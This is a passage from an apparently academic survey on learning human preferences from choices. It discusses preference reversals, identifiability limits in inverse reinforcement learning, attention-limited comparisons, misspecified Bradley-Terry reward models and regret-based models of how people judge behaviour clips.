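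In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 173 students chose between the safe and the risky gamble in each pair and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of these students, 127 (73%) asked a higher price for the risky gamble every time they had chosen the safe one. In those cases, the ranking implied by their prices was the reverse of the one implied by their choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino.

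One explanation is that people often have no ready-made ranking and construct a preference when someone asks. A question about price draws attention to the amount of money to be won, while a choice may draw attention to the chance of winning. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) offer a less radical explanation in *Preference Reversals*. They replicated the pattern and found that people took longer over choices that their prices later contradicted. They attribute the reversals to uncertainty about what the gambles are worth and a tendency to set prices too high. If they are right, the choices are probably better evidence of what people want than the prices are. Either way, a learner that combines prices, ratings and choices can't treat them all as measurements of the same ranking.

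People do not always give the same answer when they are asked the same question again. In 2024 Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. They answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. In the controversial cases, they changed their answers about 10–18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

A rate of this size would not stop a learner from finding the usual answer if it could ask each question several times, but a survey that asks only once will record some unusual answers as if they were firm preferences. How much harm this does depends on why people change their minds. Learners that fit a Bradley–Terry model treat inconsistent answers as a sign that the person values the two options almost equally. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*,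 argue that this can be a serious misreading. Someone asked whether a runaway trolley should spare her mother or 1,000 strangers might answer at random because she finds both choices unacceptable, while someone choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag might do so because she is indifferent.

Flanigan and Si model a person as having several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting her family, which may conflict without an overall ranking to resolve the conflict. This contradicts the assumption in complete rankings and LP-trees that she prefers one option in every pair. CP-nets can leave a pair unranked, but only if the survey lets her say she can't decide. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that forcing people to answer reduced a learner's accuracy, slightly on some measures and severely on others, and that letting them report indecision could considerably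 reduce the number of questions needed.

### Tests of CP-nets on people

Boutilier and colleagues call their all-else-equal representation "arguably quite natural in many circumstances". The only direct tests of this on people appear to be three small studies, a French experiment on the meaning of preference statements and two master's theses in Greek.

In the French experiment, da Silva Neves and Kaci, in *A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics*, asked 30 psychology students to rank eight restaurant menus and compare them in pairs. Each menu combined fish or meat, red or white wine, and cake or ice cream. The researchers derived general statements from each student's answers, such as "I prefer fish to meat", and tested four ways of reading them:

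- Ceteris paribus: a fish menu is better than a meat menu with the same wine and dessert.
- Strong: every fish menu is better than every meat menu.
- Optimistic: at least one fish menu is better than every meat menu.
- Pessimistic: at least one meat menu is worse than every fish menu.

Under the ceteris paribus reading, the statements contradicted each other for 36.6% of the students, compared with 10% under the strong reading and none under the other two. The ceteris paribus reading was also the worst at identifying the students' favourite menus. Da Silva Neves and Kaci conclude that the optimistic and pessimistic readings are closer to how people think.

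This conclusion is doubtful. If every fish menu is better than every meat menu, then a fish menu is also better than a meat menu with the same wine and dessert. Any ranking that satisfies the strong reading therefore satisfies the ceteris paribus reading too, so the same statements can't be contradictory more often under the ceteris paribus reading. The reported percentages must come partly from how the researchers derived or processed the statements. For the 19 students with usable results, the ceteris paribus reading also predicted their whole rankings with the smallest average error, though only by a little.

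In a Greek thesis on representing users' real preferences in CP-nets, *Αναπαράσταση πραγματικών προτιμήσεων χρηστών σε δίκτυα προτιμήσεων υπό συνθήκη* (Ζήτης, 2018), twelve people used a graphical program to draw a CP-net of their own preferences about vehicles, and then chose between pictures of vehicles. The networks did not predict a choice for 1,237 (63%) of the 1,967 usable pairs. For the other 730, they predicted the person's choice correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 48% to 84%.

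Poor self-knowledge may explain these results, since people had to describe their preferences before choosing. Ζήτης suggests several other explanations. The participants may not have understood how to draw the arrows, or CP-nets may not be expressive enough. People also repeatedly chose some vehicles against the predictions of their own networks, perhaps because they liked how those vehicles looked. If so, the networks lacked an attribute that mattered, as in Sen's examples.

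Ζήτης also describes an earlier thesis by Elena Papageorgiou, who had a program learn the networks from people's choices instead of asking people to draw them. The program predicted people's choices considerably less well than those of artificial choosers. Participants did not always make the same choices when they repeated the test, and the program did better when it used only the answers they had repeated. This suggests that unstable answers caused some of the errors, but it doesn't show how well CP-nets fit people whose answers are stable.

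The tests on car sales described earlier do not fill this gap. *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling* (Allen, Chen and colleagues, 2015), by AI researchers and psychologists including Regenwetter, argues that predicting past choices is not enough to validate a preference model. It calls for controlled experiments on people and gives a detailed design for one.

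## Can choices alone settle what someone prefers?

A learner may be unable to determine what a person prefers even if it has an unlimited record of her choices and can predict every further choice of the same kind. A preference is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, and choices alone rarely do that. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, but some could let a learner serve her badly while fitting every choice she has made.

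### Utility functions that fit the same purchases

Some of the ambiguity is only about units, because doubling every score in a utility function doesn't change any of the choices it implies, even between gambles.

Afriat's theorem shows a less trivial way that choices can fail to settle what someone prefers. Suppose a shopper buys one coffee and three teas on a day when coffee costs 2 and tea costs 1. The next day coffee costs 1 and tea costs 2, and she buys three coffees and one tea. She spends 5 each day, when the other basket would have cost 7, so she never turned down either basket for the other. Her purchases therefore do not reveal which she prefers.

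Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases passes the consistency test exactly when we can give each basket a score and each day a positive weight so that, for every two days i and j,

score of basket j ≤ score of basket i + weight of day i × (cost of basket j at day i's prices − amount spent on day i).

To get the utility of any other basket, we calculate the right-hand side for each day and take the lowest result. With weights of 1, the shopper's two baskets can have any scores that differ by at most 2. If the basket with more tea scores 1 and the other scores 0, the utility of c coffees and t teas is the smaller of 1 + (2c + t − 5) and c + 2t − 5. Swapping the two scores gives another function that fits both purchases but ranks the two baskets in the opposite order.

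Purchases at other prices would rule out some utility functions, but any finite number of purchases leaves many that fit. Any of these is good enough for describing the purchases, but the two functions predict opposite choices if a café offers the shopper either basket as a gift.

### Strength of preference and new situations

The ambiguity also matters when a decision depends on how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. Suppose a buyer prefers a yellow laptop to a black one and a black one to none. Scores of 10, 9 and 0 fit her choices, and so do 10, 1 and 0. The shop now offers her a choice between the black laptop and a gamble with a 50% chance of the yellow one and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so she should refuse it under the first set of scores and accept it under the second.

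Someone who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about how strongly she prefers an option than someone who never does. If the buyer always picks yellow over black, her choices show only the order. If she sometimes picks black by mistake, and her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, how often she picks yellow reveals the gap between the two scores. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this for reward functions, which give a number to each step of someone's behaviour. Unlimited noisy comparisons between short pieces of behaviour determine the reward of every step that can occur, while comparisons without noise leave at least the scale undetermined. But the result for noisy comparisons depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form. If the buyer errs equally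 often on every pair, her choices show nothing about how strongly she prefers one option to another.

Watching what people do reveals less about their preferences than asking them to compare options. Suppose a reward function gives a commuter 3 extra points for arriving at a station and takes 3 away when she leaves. The points cancel on every journey through the station, so her behaviour stays the same. (If she discounts the future, the bonus has to be slightly smaller than the deduction.) *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that, for choosers who follow a version of Luce's rule in a known environment, changes of this kind to the reward function are the only ones that leave behaviour the same.

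This adjustment is usually harmless, but the ambiguity can get worse when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the commuter always drives to work, meets a traffic jam on half of her drives, and would value taking the train at 5. A clear road might be worth 10 to her and a jam 2, or a clear road might be worth 4 and a jam 8 because she likes to sit and listen to the radio. Driving is worth 6 on average either way, so both explanations fit her choices. If the city then cuts the chance of a jam to 10%, driving is worth 9.2 under the first explanation, so she will keep driving, but only 4.4 under the second, so she will switch to the train.

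Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on where an action leads, and the odds of an action's outcomes change, then for any new value of that action, some reward function gives it that value and still fits all the old behaviour. A learner could settle the commuter's case by asking her to compare a clear drive with a jammed one, or by observing her choices in months with different traffic.

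This ambiguity matters more when the inferred preferences are applied to situations unlike those in the data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The recommendations were for the same kind of trips as those in the data. The paper also describes a study that inferred Danish car buyers' preferences under a very high tax on new cars and used them to predict the effects of lowering it. That forecast relies more heavily on the model's assumptions because the tax had varied little in the past. Rawat similarly argues that a reward model's scores are supported only for the kinds of responses that people compared.

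### A preference and a way of deciding

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how the person decides, for example by always picking the best option or by following Luce's rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the person's preferences into actions, including all biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

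Consider an office worker who can have soup or salad for lunch and picks soup 90% of the time. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Value of soup | Value of salad | Way of deciding | Predicted share of soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wants soup and chooses well | 1 | 0 | picks the better lunch 90% of the time | 90% |
| He wants salad and chooses badly | 0 | 1 | picks the worse lunch 90% of the time | 90% |
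| He doesn't care | 0 | 0 | picks soup 90% of the time out of habit | 90% |

If the learner initially assigns the first explanation 99 times the probability of the second, that ratio will be the same after a thousand lunches, because each choice is equally probable under both. Adding sandwiches or changing the prices doesn't help, because the second explanation reverses both every value and the way he decides, and the two reversals cancel on any menu. But an assistant ordering lunch for him would bring soup under the first explanation and salad under the second.

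Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because the planner can be "do what this person does, whatever the reward". They also prove that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make the assistant's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simple explanations, the usual scientific response to having too many, does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. A program for the reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs. Programs for other absurd pairs are also short, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour. One such pair describes a person who wants nothing and acts by rote, and another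 describes a person whose only wish is to do exactly what he does.

They also argue that the sensible pair is longer than these, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A record of the amounts they would pay includes this effect, but it doesn't show that the effect is a bias, or how far each amount was from what the goods were worth to the person.

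This part of the argument is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. If the brain really does form desires and then pursue them imperfectly, a program that does the same might be long and still be the shortest one that reproduces what people do. This objection doesn't affect the point about the minus signs, because the reversed pair would still be almost as short.

Flipping the signs of both the reward function and the planner leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A physicist who only wants predictions can ignore a similar pair of sign flips in a theory. The flips matter for an assistant because it keeps the reward function and discards the planner, so one of the two minus signs remains.

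### Would some psychology be enough?

One remedy is to assume that people usually get what they want in simple choices. This rules out the explanation that the office worker who orders soup wants salad, but not the explanation that the worker orders out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions can work. They note that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that a system which understood human concepts might need little more than an instruction to treat a body of psychological research as roughly true.

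Programming in a list of known biases is risky because the list may leave out an important one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) therefore recommends a more general assumption, resource rationality, which holds that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. For instance, people may overestimate vivid dangers as a side effect of judging risks from the first few examples that come to mind.

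Resource rationality counts strongly against the second explanation of the office worker's choices, because finding the worse lunch takes as much thought as finding the better one and gets him a worse meal. It doesn't separate the other two explanations, because he might order the same thing every day either because he loves soup or because he barely cares what he eats and sensibly saves the effort of choosing. An ordinary observer would also find those two hard to tell apart.

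Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that resource rationality can do even this much in practice. Many biases look efficient only in the environment where humans evolved, and calling them efficient there wrongly treats people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's. Armstrong and Mindermann also think it would be extremely difficult to work out which shortcuts are efficient.

### False beliefs and temptation

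Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for two errors by the chooser. She may have false beliefs, and she may discount the future hyperbolically, so a reward becomes disproportionately attractive when it is close.

Suppose a woman sets out for lunch and goes into a doughnut shop after ten minutes, although there is a vegetarian café five minutes further on. She may prefer doughnuts. She may prefer the café but wrongly believe it is closed. Or she may have meant to go to the café and given in to temptation. The last could happen if lunch at the café is worth 10, doughnuts are worth 6, and she divides each value by one plus the minutes she has to wait. The café is then worth more to her when she leaves home (0.63 to 0.55), but the doughnuts are worth more when she reaches the doughnut shop (6 to 1.7).

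Evans and colleagues' learner starts with probabilities for different combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases, and updates them based on how someone moves around a simple simulated town. A few actions often fit several combinations, in which case the output shows how plausible each one is. More behaviour can help distinguish between them. If the woman takes a detour the next day that avoids the doughnut shop, temptation becomes the more likely explanation.

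When the researchers showed the same behaviour to human observers, the learner's explanations covered the range that people gave. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the learner shares people's assumptions, which could be wrong. If the person being observed had a bias that neither the learner nor the observers accounted for, both could misjudge her in the same way.

### Options nobody noticed

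A learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered. Suppose a website lists 30 laptops, 10 per page, and a buyer looks only at the first page. If the learner treats her purchase as a rejection of the other 29, it will add 20 comparisons that she never made.

Economists often model this with rational inattention, a theory in which people weigh the benefit of learning about their options against the effort. For two options A and B with true values v_A and v_B, the theory implies that she picks A with probability

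w_A e^(v_A/λ) / (w_A e^(v_A/λ) + w_B e^(v_B/λ)).

Here λ is the cost of information, and w_A and w_B are her chances of picking each option before she learns anything about this case. If she picks A 90% of the time, the two options may be equally good, with w_A at 0.9 and w_B at 0.1, or w_A and w_B may be equal and A better by 2.2λ. If w_A is zero, she never picks A, however good it is.

Her choices can still be informative if circumstances vary in the right way. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models*, prove that a researcher can recover how observed features affect the values of the options and the cost of information, even without knowing what the choosers believed beforehand. The researcher needs enough variation in those features and some known restrictions on which feature affects what. Beliefs are harder to recover if choosers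 also differ in ways the researcher can't observe. Options that nobody picks add very little information. The proof also assumes that people allocate attention as the theory describes.

### Reward, attention and defaults

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves a negative result for the pairwise comparisons that AI developers collect. In Xing's model, the log-odds that someone picks the first of two answers equal

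default + attention × true gap in value.

The true gap is the difference she would find if she considered everything relevant. Attention measures how much of that difference affects her choice. The default covers everything else that pushes her towards one answer, such as its position or a familiar format. All three can vary from pair to pair. Suppose people pick the first answer 73% of the time, which means log-odds of 1. These explanations all fit:

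| Explanation | Default | Attention | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first answer is slightly better, and people notice | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The first answer is much better, but this is hard to see | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| The answers are equally good, and people tend to pick the first | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The second answer is better, but the default outweighs this | 2 | 1 | −1 |

With suitable defaults, any true values can fit any set of choice frequencies. More comparisons don't help, because they only measure the frequencies more precisely. If we rule out defaults, the majority's choice shows which answer is better, but not by how much.

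The same problem arises when people split evenly between two answers. The answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious error that few people notice. A Bradley–Terry model gives both answers the same score in either case. Even when people's level of attention is known, the number of comparisons needed to find out which answer is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

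Xing's result doesn't contradict Kristensen and Zhu's, because they assume a structure that connects a person's choices across many situations, while Xing lets attention and defaults differ for every pair.

### Choosers who are still learning

A new user of a streaming service may watch a few musicals before she finds out that she likes thrillers best. An observer that treats every film she watches as a considered choice will overestimate her taste for musicals. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what she likes.

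The first assumption is only that the person choosing is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find her favourite by assuming that her most recent pick is best. The observer's total loss from doing this is at most 1 more than the limit on her total loss.

No method is guaranteed to find how strong her preferences are, however long the observer watches her. Once she has settled on thrillers, she may behave the same way whether she likes comedies almost as much or much less, so more observation may not reduce the observer's average error.

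Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result for a viewer whose estimates of the films approach their true values and who always chooses by Luce's rule. She still watches comedies occasionally, and does so more often the more she likes them. The observer can therefore work out every score from how often she picks each kind of film, provided the observer knows how noisy her choices are and what the scores add up to. As with the noisy comparisons that Skalse and colleagues study, inferring the strength of her preferences depends on an assumption about her mistakes.

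### What other evidence can add

Varied situations help most when they change one possible cause and keep the others fixed. If the website moves a laptop from the third page to the first and its sales rise, buyers had probably overlooked it, because the laptop itself hasn't changed. Skalse and colleagues note that most kinds of data they study have similar blind spots within a single environment, so watching someone in a second environment may add more than collecting a second kind of data in the first. But no amount of variety can distinguish the office worker who chooses what he likes best from one with the opposite preferences who always chooses what he likes least, because both make the same choices.

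Response times have helped researchers tell circular preferences from errors. They may also help separate strong preferences from weak ones, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. They might even separate near-ties from hidden differences, if people think for a long time about two equally good answers but choose quickly when they haven't noticed an error in one of them. Xing uses data from a perceptual task to illustrate that response times and eye movements contain information that choices lack.

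However, some people are faster than others, and some questions take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one person. If that person chose apples over oranges in one second and bananas over grapes in three, the method treats the first preference as stronger, without assuming that it is three times as strong. In tests with artificial choosers, the method needed 61–83% as much data as a Bradley–Terry model to do equally well. The researchers generated the response times from the strengths of the preferences, so these tests don't show how reliably speed indicates strength in real people, who may also answer quickly out of habit.

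Asking people how strongly they prefer something, or how confident they are, is more direct than inferring it from their choices. But Kaufmann and colleagues point out that asking takes extra effort and that people may not judge their own preferences well. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to people's answers, because answering is a form of behaviour. If the office worker says he loves soup, he may be telling the truth, or he may want salad and consistently misreport it. Nearly everyone would dismiss the second possibility, but only because they assume people usually mean what they say.

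A learner can also allow answers other than picking one option. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people say that two options are equally good, or that they can't compare them because each is better in a different respect. This separates two cases that look the same when people have to pick one. But the learner then has to infer several scores for each option instead of one, which creates new ambiguity. In their model of a choice between ways of driving, for example, swapping the scores for speed and safety leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. The learner can therefore infer from the answers how much the two goals conflict, but not which score belongs to which goal.

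Finally, a learner can estimate preferences and errors together, as Evans and colleagues did. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tests this approach on AI language models instructed to play characters with 24 different sets of priorities. The characters played three games in which their own gain could conflict with that of others or with the environment. Its model of their choices allows for players who may discount the future, look only one step ahead, repeat earlier moves or act at random. This model predicted new choices better than one that assumed perfect planning, and estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not do so consistently.

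The inferred priorities also broadly matched the instructions. Researchers can't make this check with people, because nobody has written down their true priorities. But the match depends on which errors the researchers allowed for. A character that wanted to ruin the environment and always picked the least effective way to do it would have made the same moves as one that wanted to protect it.

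## What does a learned model recover when its assumptions are false?

If none of the models a learner can return fits the chooser, more data won't correct the resulting errors. These errors depend partly on which comparisons the learner sees.

### One weight per attribute

Susan wants a red shirt when her jacket and trousers match and a white one when they don't. Suppose a learner gives each attribute a single weight, adds the weights to score an outfit, and uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn differences in score into probabilities. When two outfits differ only in the shirt, the weights for the jacket and trousers cancel, so the predicted chance that she picks red is the same whatever suit she is wearing.

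If the learner sees equally many shirt choices with each of the four combinations of jacket and trousers, Susan picks red in exactly half of the choices. The best-fitting weight for a red shirt is then zero, which would mean that she doesn't care about shirt colour, although she has a definite preference every time. With ten times as many choices, the learner would still estimate zero, but with more confidence.

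Now suppose that her suits match 90% of the time in the data, so she picks red 90% of the time. The best-fitting weight is then ln 9, or about 2.2, and the model predicts red with 90% confidence for every suit. Whenever she wears a black jacket with white trousers, her robot wrongly brings a red shirt. The error is easy to miss because the model still gets 90% of her choices right as long as her suits match as often as before. If 90% of the suits in the data had clashed instead, the learner would have inferred the opposite rule with the same confidence.

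Adding a correction for the jacket and another for the trousers doesn't help. With balanced data, she picks red half the time whether the jacket is black or white, and the same is true of the trousers, so the learner estimates both corrections as zero. It needs a term for the combination of jacket and trousers, or a separate score for each of the eight outfits.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

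Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the usual fitting method finds in such cases. They measure the distance between the chooser and the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the chooser picks the first option of a pair with probability p and the model gives this probability as q, the divergence is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

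The divergence is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. For a chooser who picks the first option 90% of the time, it is 0.04 if the model predicts 80% and 0.37 if the model predicts 50%. Confident mistakes increase it the most, and it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something the chooser sometimes does.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood, given unlimited data, finds the scores that minimise the average divergence over all pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. This also holds if the scores have a restricted form, such as one weight per attribute. With balanced data, Susan's model has an average divergence of 0.69 on shirt choices. When 90% of the suits in the data match, the divergence is 0.11 for matching suits and 2.3 for clashing ones, so the average falls to 0.33. By this measure the second model fits its data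 better than the first, even though its predictions are confidently wrong for half of her suits.

A Bradley–Terry model can fit choice data exactly only if each option can be given a positive number such that, for every pair in the data, the odds of choosing one option over the other equal the ratio of their numbers. The odds around any cycle of options must then multiply to 1. Suppose a chooser picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The odds are 2 to 1 at each step and multiply to 8, so no Bradley–Terry model fits these choices exactly.

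In this case, how often each pair appears in the data determines the ranking, even though the chooser stays the same. If all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores are equal. If the data contain 1,000 comparisons of A with B, 1,000 of B with C and only 100 of A with C, the best fit ranks A first and C last. It predicts that A beats C 74% of the time, when C actually beats A 67% of the time. If the rare pair is A and B instead, B ranks first, and if it is B and C, C ranks first.

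Pukdee and colleagues confirmed the result with artificial data. They trained one set of models on choices that followed a Bradley–Terry model, and another on choices that didn't but for which that same model was the closest Bradley–Terry fit. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, both sets of learned scores converged on that model's scores, so convergence alone wouldn't have revealed that the second set's choices violated Bradley–Terry. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for the first set but only to 6.6 for the second.

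They also show that the way data are collected can make them fit Bradley–Terry exactly. Suppose a developer takes every winning answer from one source and every losing answer from another, drawing the two independently for each question. The data then satisfy the condition, and an answer's score is the logarithm of how many times more often the first source produces it than the second. So a perfect fit doesn't necessarily show that anyone's preferences have this form. If the developer instead makes each winning answer by editing the losing one, the draws are not independent and the model may fit badly.

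### What the model can tell apart

Some ranking agrees with all of Susan's rules, so giving each outfit its own score solves her problem. Separate scores don't solve it for someone with circular preferences, which no ranking can match. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study this difference in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Reward models usually score a list of numerical features describing an option, so options with the same features must get the same score. They prove that the model's average divergence from the observed choices is the sum of two parts. The first, the embedding loss, comes from treating options with the same features as identical. The second, the agreement cost, arises because no set of scores can reproduce the choice patterns that the features still capture.

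The example uses the same circle of two-thirds preferences. If the description can't distinguish A from C, the model must predict an even split between them, although C wins two-thirds of the time. Once A and C are merged, B appears to win half of its comparisons, so the preferences no longer form a circle. The whole divergence, about 0.057 per comparison, is embedding loss. If the description distinguishes all three options, the embedding loss is zero, but the preferences form a circle again and the model fits them best by giving all three options equal scores. The divergence is again about 0.057, but all of it is agreement cost.

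Dong and colleagues tested this on artificial choices and on real data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, pooling the choices of many people. As the descriptions became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at a medium level of detail. They conclude that a richer description can make a reward model worse, but the likely cause of any rise in the total is imperfect fitting. A learner with a more detailed description could always ignore the extra features and reproduce the simpler model's scores, so the best possible fit to the same choices can't get worse. Their result does show that extra detail may bring little benefit if the choices it reveals are circular.

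### Linear models of evaluators

A weighted sum can also mislead when people give scores instead of choosing. In *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026), the learner receives evaluators' ratings of an item on several criteria and their overall scores for it. Researchers often fit a linear model to such data and read the weights as the importance of each criterion. Kitch and Shah cite a survey of 83 papers that relied on linear regression, of which only 15 directly tested whether the relationship was linear.

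Suppose a reviewer gives a paper an overall score of 1 if it is both novel and sound, and 0 otherwise, so the two criteria matter equally. The data contain 10 papers that are both, 40 that are only novel and 10 that are only sound. The best-fitting weighted sum gives novelty a weight of 0.11 and soundness 0.44, because most of the novel papers are unsound and score 0. The fitted weights can even reverse the order of the reviewer's priorities. If she gives papers that are only novel a score of 0.1 and those that are only sound still get 0, she values novelty slightly more than soundness, but the fitted weights are 0.2 for novelty and 0.4 for soundness.

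Kitch and Shah prove that such reversals are possible even when the scores contain no noise. They also prove that for some evaluators whose overall score never falls when a criterion improves, the best linear model's error is within a constant factor of the error from random guessing. This holds even if the model can transform each criterion and include interactions between criteria. These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show how common such evaluators are.

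The alternative assumes only that a better rating on any criterion never lowers the overall score. It fits the most accurate function of this kind, with a penalty for departing from a linear function, and sets the size of the penalty using held-out data. In simulations where evaluators' overall score depended on the weakest criterion, linear regression had about 1.2 times this method's error with 50 examples and more than 13 times with 1,000. On hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, the new method cut the avoidable part of the error by up to 69%. But most of the error came from guests whose ratings matched on every criterion and whose overall scores still differed, so predictions for individual guests improved only modestly.

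Susan violates even this weak assumption. A red shirt makes some of her outfits better and others worse, so no function that always rises or always falls with redness can describe her preferences.

### Conflict between a person's own priorities

Flanigan and Si call it internal pluralism when one person's priorities conflict and no ranking settles the conflict. In their model, each priority has a weight and may count in favour of either option. The learner adds up the evidence for each option and keeps the two totals separate. The chooser is indifferent if both totals are small and conflicted if they are large but similar.

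In the trolley choice between 1,000 strangers and her mother, a woman's wish to save as many people as possible might provide 0.50 of evidence for saving the strangers, and her wish to protect her family 0.45 for saving her mother. In the choice between the sandwich and the plastic bag, the evidence might total 0.05 for the sandwich and 0 for the bag. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, which is 0.05 in both cases, so it predicts the same near-even split even though the combined evidence is 0.95 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

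Flanigan and Si simulated choosers who used five features to select recipients for a scarce good. The learner assumed that all answers followed the Bradley–Terry model. When a simulated chooser was undecided but had to answer, she either flipped a coin, followed her most important decisive priority, or picked the recipient most like herself. The estimated weights were off by 14–24% of the largest possible error. The table shows the learned rules' losses as a share of the difference between good and bad decisions.

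| How an undecided chooser answers | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows her top decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the recipient most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The rules usually selected a good recipient even though the weights behind them were wrong. That is reassuring if the rules only need to make good decisions in typical cases, but less so if the goal is to learn what the chooser values or to avoid even occasional bad mistakes.

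Letting choosers report that they were undecided made learning much faster. At moderate levels of indecision, the total error in the weights, which can be at most 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. A learner that received only forced answers still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though those answers followed its assumptions exactly. A learner that threw away the undecided questions had an error of 0.34. An undecided answer narrows down the weights because it shows that the evidence is either nearly balanced or weak on both sides. Asking choosers to distinguish conflict from indifference made learning almost no faster.

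The comparison may overstate the benefit of this approach. The simulated choosers reported their indecision accurately, but real people might say they are undecided to avoid thinking. The learner also picked its own questions, and undecided answers may be less useful when the questions are random. At the highest levels of indecision, forced answers that followed Bradley–Terry perfectly worked better.

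Some priorities remain hidden even when the chooser can report indecision, because they concern a whole series of decisions. Suppose a woman has two identical gifts for two children. She wants each child to get one, but she also slightly favors one of them, her nephew. If a learner asks her about each gift separately, her wish for equality doesn't favor either child, because it depends on who gets the other gift. Her answers therefore reveal only the preference for her nephew, and the learner gives him both gifts. If equality has 90% of the weight in her priorities, an even split is worth 0.95 to her and giving him both is worth 0.10. Flanigan and Si prove that no method can recover the weight of such a priority from separate comparisons alone. The learner would have to ask about both gifts together, or ask her what her priorities are.

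### Total reward or regret

A learner may also misunderstand what people are judging. Developers often train reward models by showing people two short clips of behaviour, such as a robot moving around, and asking which is better. Most methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare the clips by regret, which is how much worse the behaviour was than the best available. If chance plays no part,

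regret = value of the starting position − (reward during the clip + value of the final position),

where the value of a position is the total reward that the best behaviour would earn from there.

For example, a walker might lose 1 point for every step until she reaches her goal. Two clips each show her starting five steps away and taking two steps, directly towards the goal in the first clip and directly away from it in the second. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people choose each one half the time. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because she ends up seven steps away when she could have been three steps away. With the logistic function, the regret model predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time.

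Comparisons based on total reward can also fail to determine the goal. If we add 2 points to every step, both clips gain 4 points and the predicted choice doesn't change. But the walker now earns a point for every step and does best by never arriving. Comparing clips of different lengths would rule this out, but many datasets use a fixed length. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine which behaviour is best, with or without noise in the choices.

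Knox and colleagues also asked people to compare clips of a delivery vehicle moving around a grid of roads. The regret model predicted their choices better, and reward functions fitted with it tended to produce better driving. But the model also makes questionable assumptions. It assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. It also implies that they judge decisions and ignore luck, so they would disapprove of buying a lottery ticket even in a clip where the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is presented.

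*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward. The learner then learns how far each action falls short of the best one and treats this number as the reward. Picking the action with the highest number still gives the best behaviour as long as nothing changes. But the numbers depend on the surroundings as well as on what people want. If walking left scores −2 because it leads away from the goal, it will still score −2 after someone builds a shortcut on the left.

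### Small errors and large ones

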